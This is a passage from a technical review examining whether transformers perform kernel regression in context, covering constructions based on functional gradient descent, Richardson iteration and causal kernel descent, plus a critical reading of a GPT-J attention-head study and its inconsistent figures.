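Take two examples with labels 1 and 0, a kernel value of 1 between each input and itself, 0.5 between the two inputs, and a ridge of 0.5. The equations are

$$1.5\, w_1 + 0.5\, w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.5\, w_1 + 1.5\, w_2 = 0,$$

and the solution is $w = (0.75, -0.25)$. The first coefficient raises the function at the second input by 0.375, although the label there is 0. The negative coefficient removes 0.25 of this, and the ridge prevents it from removing the rest.

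If the kernel is a Gaussian of bandwidth 1, the two inputs lie about 1.18 apart. A new input one unit beyond the second has kernel values of about 0.09 and 0.61 with the two examples. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator predicts 0.13 there, while kernel ridge regression predicts −0.08, which cannot be an average of the labels 0 and 1. A model that computed the ridge regression function would have a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel based on distance, but it would not be averaging labels.

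If a Gaussian process with kernel $K$ generates the labels and the ridge equals the noise variance, kernel ridge regression is equivalent to Gaussian process regression and gives the best prediction under squared error. Any model that learns such a task well must therefore make predictions close to those of kernel ridge regression, whatever its layers compute.

In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review covering statistics and large pretrained models, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) claim a general equivalence between adaptation to context and kernel ridge regression. It holds under squared loss, with linear prediction heads and fixed features. A transformer's features change from layer to layer and during training, so the equivalence does not establish what a trained transformer computes.

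### Each layer as a step of functional gradient descent

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) replaces the softmax with a general function of queries and keys, which may be a strict kernel. Each token holds an input and a number that starts as the label, or as zero for the new input.

Functional gradient descent changes a whole function at each step instead of a list of weights. Starting from $f_0 = 0$, it computes

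$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r \sum_i \bigl(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\bigr)\, K(x_i, x),$$

where $r$ is the step size. The first step uses the labels themselves, as in the one-step derivation by Dragutinović and colleagues. Every later step uses the residuals, the differences between the labels and the current predictions.

A layer can carry out one such step by updating the stored number $s_j$ of every token:

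$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - r \sum_i K(x_i, x_j)\, s_i,$$

where the sum runs over the labelled examples. After each layer, an example's number equals its residual, and the number at the new input equals minus the current prediction. With the two examples above and $r = 0.5$, the numbers change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.25) in the first layer. The second example now holds −0.25 because the current function is 0.25 above its label, and the next layer uses −0.25 in place of the label 0. In this construction, the query and key matrices are the identity on the inputs. The kernel is therefore symmetric in every layer, but from the second layer on the values are no longer labels.

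The iteration has no ridge. With unlimited depth, the coefficients in the example approach (1.33, −0.67), and the function passes through both labels exactly.

Putting the softmax back divides each update by the total kernel weight at that position, $d(x) = \sum_j K(x, x_j)$. In a single layer this only changes the step size. In a deep network it also changes the answer, because the examples' own numbers now move at different rates. Adding up the updates over infinitely many layers gives

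$$f_\infty(x) = \frac{1}{d(x)} \sum_{i,j} K(x, x_i)\, \bigl[K^{-1}\bigr]_{ij}\, d(x_j)\, y_j.$$

This function also fits every label, but it can differ greatly from kernel regression between and beyond the examples. At the new input, one unit past the second example, it gives −0.60, while the iteration without the softmax gives −0.28. Stacking softmax layers of this simple kind therefore does not produce kernel regression in the limit, unless something corrects for the division.

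### Matching the attention function to the data

Cheng and colleagues prove that their construction approaches the best possible prediction as the number of layers grows, provided that the labels come from a noiseless Gaussian process whose kernel equals the attention function. To test this, they trained transformers with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on each of three kinds of labels, generated with a linear, ReLU or exponential similarity function. The inputs lay on the unit sphere.

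Among the non-softmax transformers, the one whose attention function matched the data generally had the lowest loss. Softmax did better than this pattern suggests when there were few layers. On exponential data, a three-layer softmax model beat the matching exponential model when the prompt had at least six examples. With 14 examples, the gap between the two models was very small at six or more layers, and with six examples, the exponential model was best at five or more layers. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the softmax algorithm needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently. The limit derived above is consistent with the second part of this conjecture, since the softmax iteration approaches a different function as depth increases.

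The theorem requires a positive semi-definite kernel, but the ReLU of a dot product is not positive semi-definite. Cheng and colleagues therefore had to reverse the sign of some eigenvalues to obtain a valid distribution of labels. Even the matching ReLU transformer's loss stayed clearly above the lowest achievable loss, and extra layers did not close the gap.

Different heads can also use different functions. A model with one linear and one exponential head did as well as the linear single-head model on linear data and the exponential single-head model on exponential data. It beat both when the labels depended linearly on two input components and exponentially on the other three. Cheng and colleagues retrained the weights for each dataset, so training determined how the model combined the functions that the designers had supplied.

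Choosing an attention function is much like choosing a kernel in classical statistics. The choice builds in an assumption about how labels vary with inputs, and training can adjust the width, the step sizes and the mixture of heads but not the function itself. When a model whose attention function matches the data's kernel predicts well, the match comes from the design rather than from training. An ordinary transformer uses softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. For vectors of equal length this corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, so tests on data from a Gaussian kernel are the most favourable for an ordinary transformer.

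Cheng and colleagues prove that a setting of the weights that implements functional gradient descent is a stationary point of the training loss, meaning the gradient is zero there. A stationary point need not be a minimum, and they do not prove that training reaches it. The theorem also assumes rotationally symmetric data and restricts the weights so that queries and keys depend only on the inputs and the value matrix cannot alter the inputs.

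Cheng and colleagues trained three-layer models on prompts with 30 examples and measured how far each QK matrix was from a multiple of the identity, after correcting for the covariance of the inputs. Most matrices converged towards it across several combinations of data and attention function. A few stalled at a normalised distance of about 0.2, and the researchers could not tell whether optimisation had failed or had found another solution. The symmetric kernel emerged from training, but within a restricted architecture. When the value matrix was allowed to alter the inputs, the layers also learned to rescale the inputs between gradient steps. This freedom may let a mismatched attention function still reach the best prediction, so good predictions alone do not identify the kernel.

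### Richardson iteration with softmax attention

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, keep the standard softmax and let the feed-forward layers make the correction. Their network solves the linear system for the coefficients $w$. Richardson iteration is a simple way to solve such a system: start with $w = 0$, compute how far each equation is from being satisfied, and change each coefficient in proportion to that residual. "Preconditioned" means that the method first rescales the equations to make convergence faster. Here it divides each equation by the corresponding row sum of the kernel matrix:

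$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, D^{-1} \bigl(y - (K + \lambda I)\, w\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of row sums and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the two-example problem, each row of $K$ sums to 1.5. The rule that Yan and colleagues use for their numerical comparisons gives $\eta = 0.75$, so each step adds half the residual. This is the same as dividing the residual by 2, the row sum of $K + \lambda I$. The last column gives the prediction at the new input one unit beyond the second example.

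| Steps | Coefficients | Residual that remains | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.625, −0.125) | (0.125, −0.125) | −0.02 |
| 3 | (0.6875, −0.1875) | (0.0625, −0.0625) | −0.05 |
| Limit | (0.75, −0.25) | (0, 0) | −0.08 |

After one step, the two coefficients are proportional to the labels and their sum is correct, so only their difference still has to grow. The negative coefficient appears in the second step, and from then on the error halves with each step. In general, the method is slowest at separating examples with very similar inputs and different labels.

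A softmax head can compute the central product in this update. If its scores are $-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2v^2$, where $v$ is the bandwidth, the attention weights equal the entries of $D^{-1}K$. With the current coefficients as values, the head outputs $D^{-1}Kw$. In the second step of the example, each of the two points attends to itself with weight 2/3 and to the other with weight 1/3, so the coefficients (0.5, 0) give averages of 0.33 and 0.17. The head is a Gaussian kernel smoother that averages coefficients instead of labels.

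The rest of the update involves one token at a time:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta \left(\frac{y_i - \lambda w_i}{D_i} - \text{average}_i \right).$$

For the second example, this gives $0 + 0.75\,(0 - 0.167) = -0.125$, as in the table. The feed-forward layers must divide by $D_i$, which the softmax has cancelled. An extra token can recover it. If that token has an unnormalised weight of 1, it receives the attention weight $a = 1/(1 + D_i)$, so $a/(1-a) = 1/D_i$. With $D_i = 1.5$, $a$ is 0.4 and $a/(1-a)$ is 0.67. The feed-forward layers approximate $a/(1-a)$ with straight-line pieces, and they compute products from squares, since $(p+q)^2 - (p-q)^2 = 4pq$. At the end, they multiply the new input's average by that input's total weight, which removes the distortion that the softmax would otherwise leave.

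Depth grows linearly with the number of Richardson steps. The construction uses three blocks to prepare these quantities, two for each step, and two to read out the prediction, where a block is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. For an error of order $\varepsilon$, the number of steps grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the width of the feed-forward layers grows like $\sqrt{N/\varepsilon}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

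Yan and colleagues prove these bounds for bounded data and a Gaussian kernel. The constant in the error bound is independent of $N$ only because they let the ridge grow in proportion to $N$. Their experiments fix the noise variance, so the ridge per example shrinks as the prompt grows, and the guarantee weakens.

### Comparing layers with four solvers

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, Yan and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The inputs had five components, the prompts contained up to 40 examples, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. The main model had 12 layers with eight heads each and was trained on about 32 million sequences. It differed from the construction in its number of heads, activation function and use of layer normalisation.

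They then froze the model and trained a linear probe for each layer, which is a linear map from the layer's vector at the new input to a prediction. The probes give an error for every layer, which Yan and colleagues compared with the error after every step of four standard methods:

- preconditioned Richardson iteration, which needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number (the ratio of the system's largest to its smallest eigenvalue, after rescaling)
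- conjugate gradient, which solves the same system with directions chosen in light of earlier steps, and needs a number proportional to the square root of the condition number
- gradient descent on a regularised squared loss, which needs a number proportional to its square
- Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent and needs a number proportional to the condition number itself.

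The transformer's error fell smoothly from layer to layer, with similar spacing between the curves for different prompt lengths. The error curves for Richardson iteration had the same shape. Conjugate gradient levelled off within a few steps, while gradient descent and Nesterov's method had not reached the transformer's final error after 200 steps.

For a finer comparison, Yan and colleagues treated the errors at all positions of a sequence as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the transformer's vector and each solver's. They then found the Richardson step that best matched each layer. Between layers 2 and 10, this step rose almost linearly with depth ($R^2$ = 0.976, where 1 is a perfect straight line). They left out the first layer and the last two, where the trend did not hold. None of the other three methods showed such steady progress.

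The error curves match in shape but not in speed. The figure comparing them plots 12 layers against 200 Richardson steps, whereas the construction needs two blocks per step. The trained network therefore does not follow the construction literally, and another algorithm with a similar smooth decline might fit just as well.

The results also do not distinguish Richardson iteration from functional gradient descent. The gradient descent in this comparison changes the coefficients by $-\eta K\bigl((K + \lambda I)w - y\bigr)$, and the extra factor of $K$ makes it slow. In the two-example problem, its first step gives (0.33, 0.17), where the second coefficient has the wrong sign. Cheng and colleagues take the gradient in the kernel's feature space, which removes that factor. With a ridge added, their method becomes Richardson iteration without the division by row sums. Yan and colleagues conclude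 that the transformer resembles a solver of linear systems more than a gradient-based optimiser, but their evidence counts only against the slower kind of gradient descent.

Their other experiments tested how much the match depends on the kernel, the softmax, and the numbers of heads and layers. They repeated the training with labels from the arc-cosine kernel, which describes a very wide random layer of ReLU units. Richardson iteration was then the most similar method in 7 of the 12 layers, compared with 11 for the Gaussian kernel, and the $R^2$ fell to 0.928. With linear attention instead of softmax, no single method matched the transformer on all three input distributions. Changing the number of heads from one to eight made little difference. Models with 24 layers still resembled Richardson iteration most, although the linear trend was clearest in the earlier layers. The evidence is therefore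 strongest where both the data and the attention formula favour a Gaussian kernel.

Yan and colleagues also tested the trained model on noise levels from 0.001 to 1. The table gives errors for inputs on the sphere, relative to kernel ridge regression with the correct ridge for each noise level, which is the best predictor.

| Noise in the test data | Transformer | Ridge fixed at the training noise |
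|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 (as in training) | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 5.59 |

The transformer behaves roughly like a solver with a fixed ridge that stops before it converges. Stopping early leaves the coefficients too small, which hurts when the labels are clean and helps when they are very noisy. The test is weaker evidence about which algorithm the model uses, because a model trained at only one noise level has no examples from which to learn to adjust to others, and most iterative methods would show the same effect of early stopping.

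All of this evidence is about predictions. The probes don't show that the hidden vectors contain the coefficients $w$ or that the attention weights equal $D^{-1}K$, and Yan and colleagues describe the noise result as a behavioural equivalence.

### Next-token prediction with a causal mask

*Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2025) studies sequences in which every token is a function of the one before, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, where $f$ changes from sequence to sequence. Each token is both the label of its predecessor and the input for its successor, so the sequence, like a language model's prompt, is not divided into separate input-label pairs. A causal mask also prevents each position from using later examples, so the model cannot run ordinary gradient descent on the whole sequence.

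Their alternative, causal kernel descent, keeps a guess $u_t$ for the token after position $t$ and updates it in each layer:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t - \eta \left( \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, u_s - \sum_{s < t} A_{ts}\, x_{s+1} \right).$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is either the kernel value $k(x_t, x_s)$ or that value divided by its row sum, as in a softmax. The update corrects the current guess by comparing earlier guesses with the tokens that actually followed. If every token has a kernel value of 1 with itself, the unnormalised iteration settles at $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = k(x_2, x_1)\, x_2$ and

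$$u_3 = k(x_3, x_1)\, x_2 + k(x_3, x_2)\,(x_3 - u_2).$$

The second example thus contributes only the part of $x_3$ that the earlier guess missed. A plain kernel average would count the overlap between the two examples twice.

Two heads suffice for each layer, after an initial layer has copied the preceding token into every position. One head subtracts the guesses. It compares current tokens with each other, so its QK matrix is symmetric. The other compares the current token with the token before each earlier position and copies the token at that position, as an induction head does, but with a kernel that gives partial weight to similar tokens. This second head's QK matrix is asymmetric, even though a single symmetric kernel determines all the weights.

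Sander and Peyré prove that the prediction approaches the true next token as first the number of layers and then the length of the sequence grow. The proof covers noiseless sequences generated by linear functions that preserve vector lengths, with a dot-product or an exponential kernel, and noiseless periodic sequences, with an exponential kernel. It does not require labels from a Gaussian process, although the tokens are vectors of length one, which makes the exponential kernel equivalent to a Gaussian one. They report only numerical evidence that the error falls for a family of nonlinear functions.

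Training plays a small part in this work. The experiment fine-tuned a six-layer softmax model, starting from the constructed weights, on sequences of 100 tokens. The fine-tuned model did much better than the constructed one, and after about 20 tokens it beat the constructed algorithm with infinite depth. Training must therefore have changed the computation in a way the theory does not describe. The experiment does not show whether training from random weights would find causal kernel descent.

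### Kernels adapted across tasks

In the studies above, either the kernel treats all input directions alike or the theory prescribes a fixed correction. Real tasks may share a structure in which only a few directions matter. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier comparison of attention scores with a Gaussian kernel to such tasks. "Adaptive" in the title means that the model learns which directions to use by training on many tasks.

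In one set of tasks, inputs have five components, but the labels depend on only two fixed combinations of them, given by a matrix $U$. The function of those two combinations is a polynomial with new random coefficients in every task. The reference estimator is Nadaraya-Watson regression with the kernel

$$\exp\!\left(-\lVert U^\top (x - x_i) \rVert^2 / h^2\right).$$

This kernel is anisotropic and ignores differences between inputs in directions that do not affect the labels. In the other set, the labels are linear functions of the inputs, with coefficient vectors that all lie in one two-dimensional subspace. The reference estimator for this set is least squares within that subspace. It also gives a weighted sum of labels, but the weights depend on all the inputs and can be negative.

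Shen and colleagues trained a transformer on each set and correlated the attention scores in its last layer with four candidate kernels, using 5,000 prompts of 16 examples. The table gives average correlations.

| Candidate kernel | Polynomial tasks | Linear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, relevant directions only | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian, all directions | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Least squares, relevant directions only | 0.51 | 0.66 |
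| Least squares, all directions | 0.33 | 0.41 |

For both sets, kernels restricted to the relevant directions fit much better. Nothing in the architecture singles out those directions, so the model must have learned them from the training tasks. This agrees with Collins and colleagues' theoretical result that the best QK matrix projects inputs onto the relevant directions.

The shape of the kernel is less certain. The Gaussian form has a clear lead on the polynomial tasks, and this result was not built into the data, since the labels there do not come from a Gaussian process. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. On the linear tasks, the difference between 0.66 and 0.64 is far smaller than the standard deviation across prompts, about 0.25, so the scores cannot distinguish a model that solves a least-squares problem from one that averages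 nearby labels. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the weights, so scores that are all positive can correlate well with least-squares weights that are partly negative.

Shen and colleagues also construct transformers that compute the two reference estimators and derive bounds on the error of the best-fitting network. As in the earlier work on manifolds, the bounds hold whether or not that network has learned the same kernel.

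## Kernel regression in pretrained language models

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that large language models answer a prompt of solved examples by averaging the examples' labels, weighted by a kernel. This would be more surprising than a small transformer learning a similar rule from regression prompts alone, because large language models train on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. They support the proposal with a theorem about an idealised model of text and with measurements on GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters.

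The claim has become more modest over time. The 2023 abstract states the hypothesis that language models "can simulate kernel regression", and another version is titled *In-Context Learning of Large Language Models Explained as Kernel Regression*. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), offers a perspective on the models' behaviour instead of a hypothesis about what they compute, though its abstract still reports that attention and hidden features match kernel regression.

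### Text from hidden states

Han and colleagues take their setting from Xie and colleagues (2022), who had explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference. A hidden Markov model produces text by moving through a chain of states that the reader never sees. In each state it emits one token at random, with probabilities that belong to that state, and then moves at random to a next state. Suppose there are two states, one for praise and one for complaint. The model emits "good" with probability 0.2 in the first and 0.05 in the second, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. The matrix

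$$T_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.005 & 0.045 \end{pmatrix}$$

then holds the probability of emitting "good" and moving from the row's state to the column's state. Multiplying the matrices of all the tokens in a text $x$ gives a matrix $T_x$, which contains everything about $x$ that matters for predicting what follows.

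Each task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, has its own starting state in the hidden Markov model, and the pretraining text is a mixture of texts from all the tasks. A prompt contains $n$ examples, each made up of an input, its label and a delimiter such as a line break, and ends with the new input. The ideal predictor is given the hidden Markov model but has to infer the task from the examples.

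The theorem needs two assumptions. First, after a delimiter, the model must always move to one of the starting states, as if a new text began after each line break. Second, the tasks must be easy to tell apart. For any two tasks, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable a text is under its own task than under the other, must exceed $\ln(1/(\epsilon_r \epsilon_d))$. Here $\epsilon_r$ is the smallest probability of emitting the delimiter and $\epsilon_d$ the smallest probability of moving to a task's starting state. If these are 0.1 and 0.01, the divergence must be above 6.9, so a typical example has to be about 1,000 times more probable under its own task than under the other. A short film review followed by "positive" may not be that distinctive.

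### The theorem and the error that remains

Han and colleagues define the kernel

$$K(x, x') = \text{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \text{vec}(T_{x'}),$$

where $\text{vec}$ writes the entries of a matrix as one long vector and $\Sigma$ holds the covariances of those entries over pretraining text. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if they have similar implications for what comes next, and the inverse of $\Sigma$ reduces the influence of features that vary a lot. Putting $K$ into the Nadaraya-Watson formula, with one-hot labels, gives a predicted probability for every possible next token. The theorem bounds how far this can be from the ideal predictor's probability.

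The proof has three sources of error. The ideal predictor is unsure of the task, but under the two assumptions its doubt shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. A sum over $n$ examples also replaces an average over all possible inputs, which the proof bounds by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{4m}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of distinct tokens and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the bound fails. The last error arises because $\Sigma$ describes pretraining text in general, while the correct matrix for the prompt is that of its task. It is at most $\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta$, where $\eta$ limits the size of the matrices $T_x$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ measures how much the two inverse matrices differ. This term does not contain $n$, so it remains however long the prompt is.

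The part that shrinks with more examples is still large for realistic prompts. With 50,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.49 for 32 examples and 0.09 for 1,000, when the largest possible error in a probability is 1. The remaining error is small only if the task's texts have nearly the same covariances as pretraining text, while the second assumption requires tasks that differ strongly from one another. Both conditions can hold at once, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet.

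The proof also has two gaps. It divides the weighted labels by $n$, but the theorem divides them by the sum of the kernel values. And $T_x$ gives the joint probability of $x$ and the next token, but the proof requires the probability of the next token given $x$. Both gaps close if each $T_x$ is divided by the probability of $x$ under the task and $\Sigma$ uses average products instead of covariances around the mean. The kernel values between the new input and the examples then average 1, so the two ways of dividing agree as $n$ grows.

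The resulting formula is linear regression of the labels on the features in $T_x$, with $\Sigma$ fixed in advance by the pretraining text. The theorem's kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite, but the formula is not a smoother, because its weights need not be positive or fall with distance. For example, if the features are $(1, u)$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, then $K = 1 + u u'$. For a new input with $u = 2$, an identical example gets a kernel value of 5, an example at $u' = 3$ gets 7, and one at $u' = -1$ gets −1.

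### Why the analogy with attention is loose

The theorem describes an ideal predictor. To relate it to a transformer, Han and colleagues match the labels with the value vectors, the features in $T_x$ with the queries and keys, and the kernel with the exponentiated attention score. They call this a loose analogy. Attention exponentiates the dot product, while the theorem's kernel uses it directly, and they treat this difference as a change of feature space. The difference matters because a softmax head could not give the example at $u' = -1$ its negative weight.

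They expect a transformer to use the kernel formula because it has a fixed number of layers. Computing the ideal prediction by multiplying the matrices for the whole prompt takes about $2n$ multiplications in a row for $n$ examples. With the kernel formula, earlier layers summarise each example separately and a single attention layer combines the labels. This argument makes the kernel route plausible but doesn't rule out direct multiplication, because the matrices can be multiplied in pairs. A prompt with 32 examples would then need only about six rounds of multiplication, and GPT-J has 28 layers.

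### One head's vote in GPT-J

Han and colleagues could not compute the theorem's kernel for real text, because nobody knows the hidden Markov model behind it. Instead, they tested what the analogy implies for GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. Their main dataset was SST-2, which contains short passages from film reviews labeled positive or negative.

They first recorded where the last token of each prompt attends, since GPT-J predicts the answer from that position. Much of the attention goes to the last few tokens of the new input, especially in the first three layers, and to the first few tokens of the prompt. Attention also concentrates on the label tokens of the examples, as label averaging requires.

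The central test turns each head into a kernel regressor. For example $i$, Han and colleagues take the largest attention weight $a_i$ that the head gives to any token of the input or its label. The head's vote is the label with the largest total weight:

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max \frac{\sum_i a_i\, e(y_i)}{\sum_i a_i},$$

where $e(y_i)$ is the one-hot label. If two positive examples have weights of 0.10 and 0.02 and two negative ones 0.06 and 0.05, the vote is positive by 0.12 to 0.11. On SST-2, the best head is head 10 in layer 17. Its vote agreed with GPT-J's answer for 89.2 per cent of the prompts and with the correct label for 86.4 per cent. The other heads with high agreement are in nearby layers.

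The first table gives the percentage agreement with GPT-J's answers on six tasks. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews, and the last three tasks involve classifying tweets. One column uses the best head for each task, and the other uses the single head with the best average across the tasks.

| Task | Best head for the task | Same head for all tasks |
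|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| MNLI | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 83.6 | 71.4 |
| Hate speech | 76.8 | 74.0 |
| Irony | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| Offensive language | 76.8 | 74.0 |

The second gives accuracy against the correct labels. The last two columns use kernel regression with MiniLM and BERT sentence encoders, separate networks that turn a sentence into a vector.

| Task | GPT-J | Best head for the task | Same head for all tasks | MiniLM | BERT |
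|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| MNLI | 38.3 | 97.4 | 80.8 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 67.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Hate speech | 53.9 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| Irony | 51.9 | 58.4 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| Offensive language | 54.2 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 58.8 | 59.7 |

The SST-2 results are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Ordinary sentence similarity does no better than guessing, but the attention weights of a single head recover most of GPT-J's accuracy. The head must therefore select examples by something relevant to the task.

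### Problems with the numbers

Several of the reported figures conflict. GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 is 89.6 per cent in the text but 80.5 per cent in the table. The text describes 86.4 per cent as the best head's agreement with the correct labels, but the tables list it as the head's agreement with GPT-J. The heads' results for hate speech and offensive language are identical in all four columns, which is very unlikely for two different datasets.

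The MNLI results contradict each other. GPT-J is right on 38.3 per cent of the prompts and the best head on 97.4 per cent. They can both be right on at most 38.3 per cent of the prompts and both wrong on at most 2.6 per cent, so their agreement cannot exceed 40.9 per cent, but the reported figure is 62.8. For the head that serves all six tasks, the limit is 57.5 per cent and the reported figure is 62.2. The two tables therefore cannot describe the same heads on the same prompts.

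Even without this conflict, a head that scores 97.4 per cent would not explain the answers of a model that scores 38.3 per cent. The hypothesis is about how GPT-J arrives at its answers, including the wrong ones, so a kernel regressor that does far better than GPT-J is evidence that GPT-J is doing something else. Han and colleagues instead count the high scores in favour of the head's kernel. Such accuracy on a hard three-way task also suggests that the prompts may have given away the answer, for instance through their mix of labels, but Han and colleagues do not explain the accuracy.

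Han and colleagues chose the best of 448 heads for each task by its agreement with GPT-J, and they describe no separate data for making the choice, so some of the best head's lead is luck. Luck alone cannot explain the SST-2 result, because if all 448 heads guessed independently on 500 two-way questions, the best would reach only about 57 per cent. The column for a single head is fairer, although that head was chosen using the same six tasks. In that column, agreement drops by 12 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 9 on irony.

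More importantly, Han and colleagues do not report results for two simple rules that could agree with GPT-J quite often: always giving GPT-J's most frequent answer, and counting the labels in the prompt with equal weights. On the three tweet tasks, GPT-J is right only 52 to 54 per cent of the time. If it answered "not offensive" for three quarters of the tweets, a rule that always gave this answer would agree with it 75 per cent of the time, about as often as the heads do. Without GPT-J's distribution of answers, the figures between 64 and 77 per cent for these tasks are hard to interpret.

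Agreement between votes is also a weak test of label averaging. In the case with totals of 0.12 and 0.11, averaging the labels gives "positive" a probability of 0.52. GPT-J could give it a probability of 0.95 and the vote would still count as a match. A stricter test would compare the probabilities, or change the label of one example in the prompt and check whether the predicted probability shifts by that example's weight.

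### What the head compares

Han and colleagues also looked for the kind of similarity behind the weights. The features in $T_x$ determine what is likely to follow $x$, so they measured prediction similarity, which is the dot product of the model's next-token probabilities after each of the two texts,

$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\, P(o \mid x').$$

To compute the similarity measure, GPT-J processed each text on its own, without the rest of the prompt. The measure is a strict kernel because it is an inner product. The paper acknowledges that its correlation with the attention weights is not high for any head, and suggests that next-token probabilities lose part of the information in $T_x$. The heads with the higher correlations are roughly the ones whose votes agree with GPT-J's output. This match is only a resemblance between two heat maps, and most of the variation in the attention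 weights remains unexplained.

They then used ridge regression to train linear probes for each head. One set used the value vectors to predict an example's label, and the other used the key vectors to predict GPT-J's most likely next token for the example's input. Both worked best at the label token, which receives most of the attention. This is almost guaranteed for the values, because they are computed at the label itself. The result for the keys is more informative, because the key at the label token has to carry information about the text before it. Neither probe shows that GPT-J uses the information.

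These measurements don't establish whether the head's averaging produces GPT-J's answer or reflects an answer computed earlier. By layer 17, earlier layers may already have encoded that the new input is positive. If the query then contains "positive" and the keys contain the labels, the head attends to positive examples and its vote is positive. This would also produce high agreement and a link with prediction similarity. One could distinguish the two by removing the head or scrambling its weights and checking whether GPT-J's answers change, but Han and colleagues report no such intervention.

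They argue that their account explains three earlier findings about prompts. Performance improves when the examples resemble the new input, which they compare to narrowing the bandwidth. It drops when random words replace the label words, because the model can only return labels it has seen. It also drops when the examples are unusual, in line with the theorem's remaining error term. However, the theorem's kernel has no bandwidth, and nearly any method that learns from the examples would predict the first and third findings.

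### Example order

Han and colleagues name two findings that their account does not explain. The first, from Lu and colleagues (2022), is that reordering the examples in a prompt can greatly change a model's accuracy. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel predicts no change, because a sum over examples is the same in any order.

A defender of the kernel regression account can reply that the order of the examples affects the weights through the embeddings. Under GPT-J's causal mask, the third example's key can contain information about the first two examples but not the fourth. Reordering the examples therefore changes their keys, and the same QK matrix produces different weights.

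Under this reply, the estimator keeps its form, but its kernel is no longer the one in the theorem, where $K(x, x')$ depends only on the two texts. The triviality objection also applies again, because a kernel that may depend on the whole prompt can fit any positive weights. Han and colleagues measured prediction similarity on isolated texts, so their test assumes a kernel that does not depend on the context.

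A more specific version of the reply can be tested. Suppose the weight on an example is a content kernel times a factor $g$ that depends only on the example's position in the prompt, like the positional kernels in GPT-2. Let $g$ be 0.4 for the first position and 0.6 for the second. If the prompt has two equally similar examples, one positive and one negative, the later one wins, and swapping them reverses the answer. Under this version, swapping any two examples between these positions multiplies the ratio of their weights by the same number, $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$, in favour of the example that moves later. If the change varied from one pair to another, this version would be wrong.

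Because of the causal mask, the order of examples can affect the prediction even with a fixed kernel and no positional information. Sander and Peyré's causal kernel descent does not average labels. It gives each example a coefficient based on the part of its label that the earlier examples failed to predict. Take two examples with labels 1 and 0, a kernel value of 0.5 between them, and a new input whose kernel values with them are 0.09 and 0.61. If the example with label 1 comes first, the coefficients are 1 and −0.5 and the prediction is about −0.21. If the example with label 0 comes first, the coefficients are 0 and 1 and the prediction is 0.09.

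### Random labels

The second unexplained finding is that language models are fairly robust when the examples have random labels, so that a positive review may be labeled "negative" (Min et al., 2022). But a weighted average of random labels contains no information about the new input, however good the kernel is, so its accuracy should fall to chance.

Han and colleagues attribute the robustness to abilities the model gained in pretraining, such as picking up linguistic cues in the prompt, and describe their theory as a partial explanation. In kernel terms, the model's own guess could act as an additional example, much as the beginning-of-sequence token did in the Markov chain experiments. If that guess has 60 per cent of the weight, it decides a two-way choice whatever the labels in the prompt are. The kernel then describes only a minor part of the answer, and the rest comes from whatever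 produced the guess.

Random labels would also make a better test of the head in layer 17. When the labels are correct, a vote over similar examples gives mostly the same answers as a model that ignores the labels. Random labels would make their answers differ, because the vote follows the labels in the prompt. If GPT-J still answers correctly with random labels, the head's vote cannot match its answers.

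### The dispute over gradient descent

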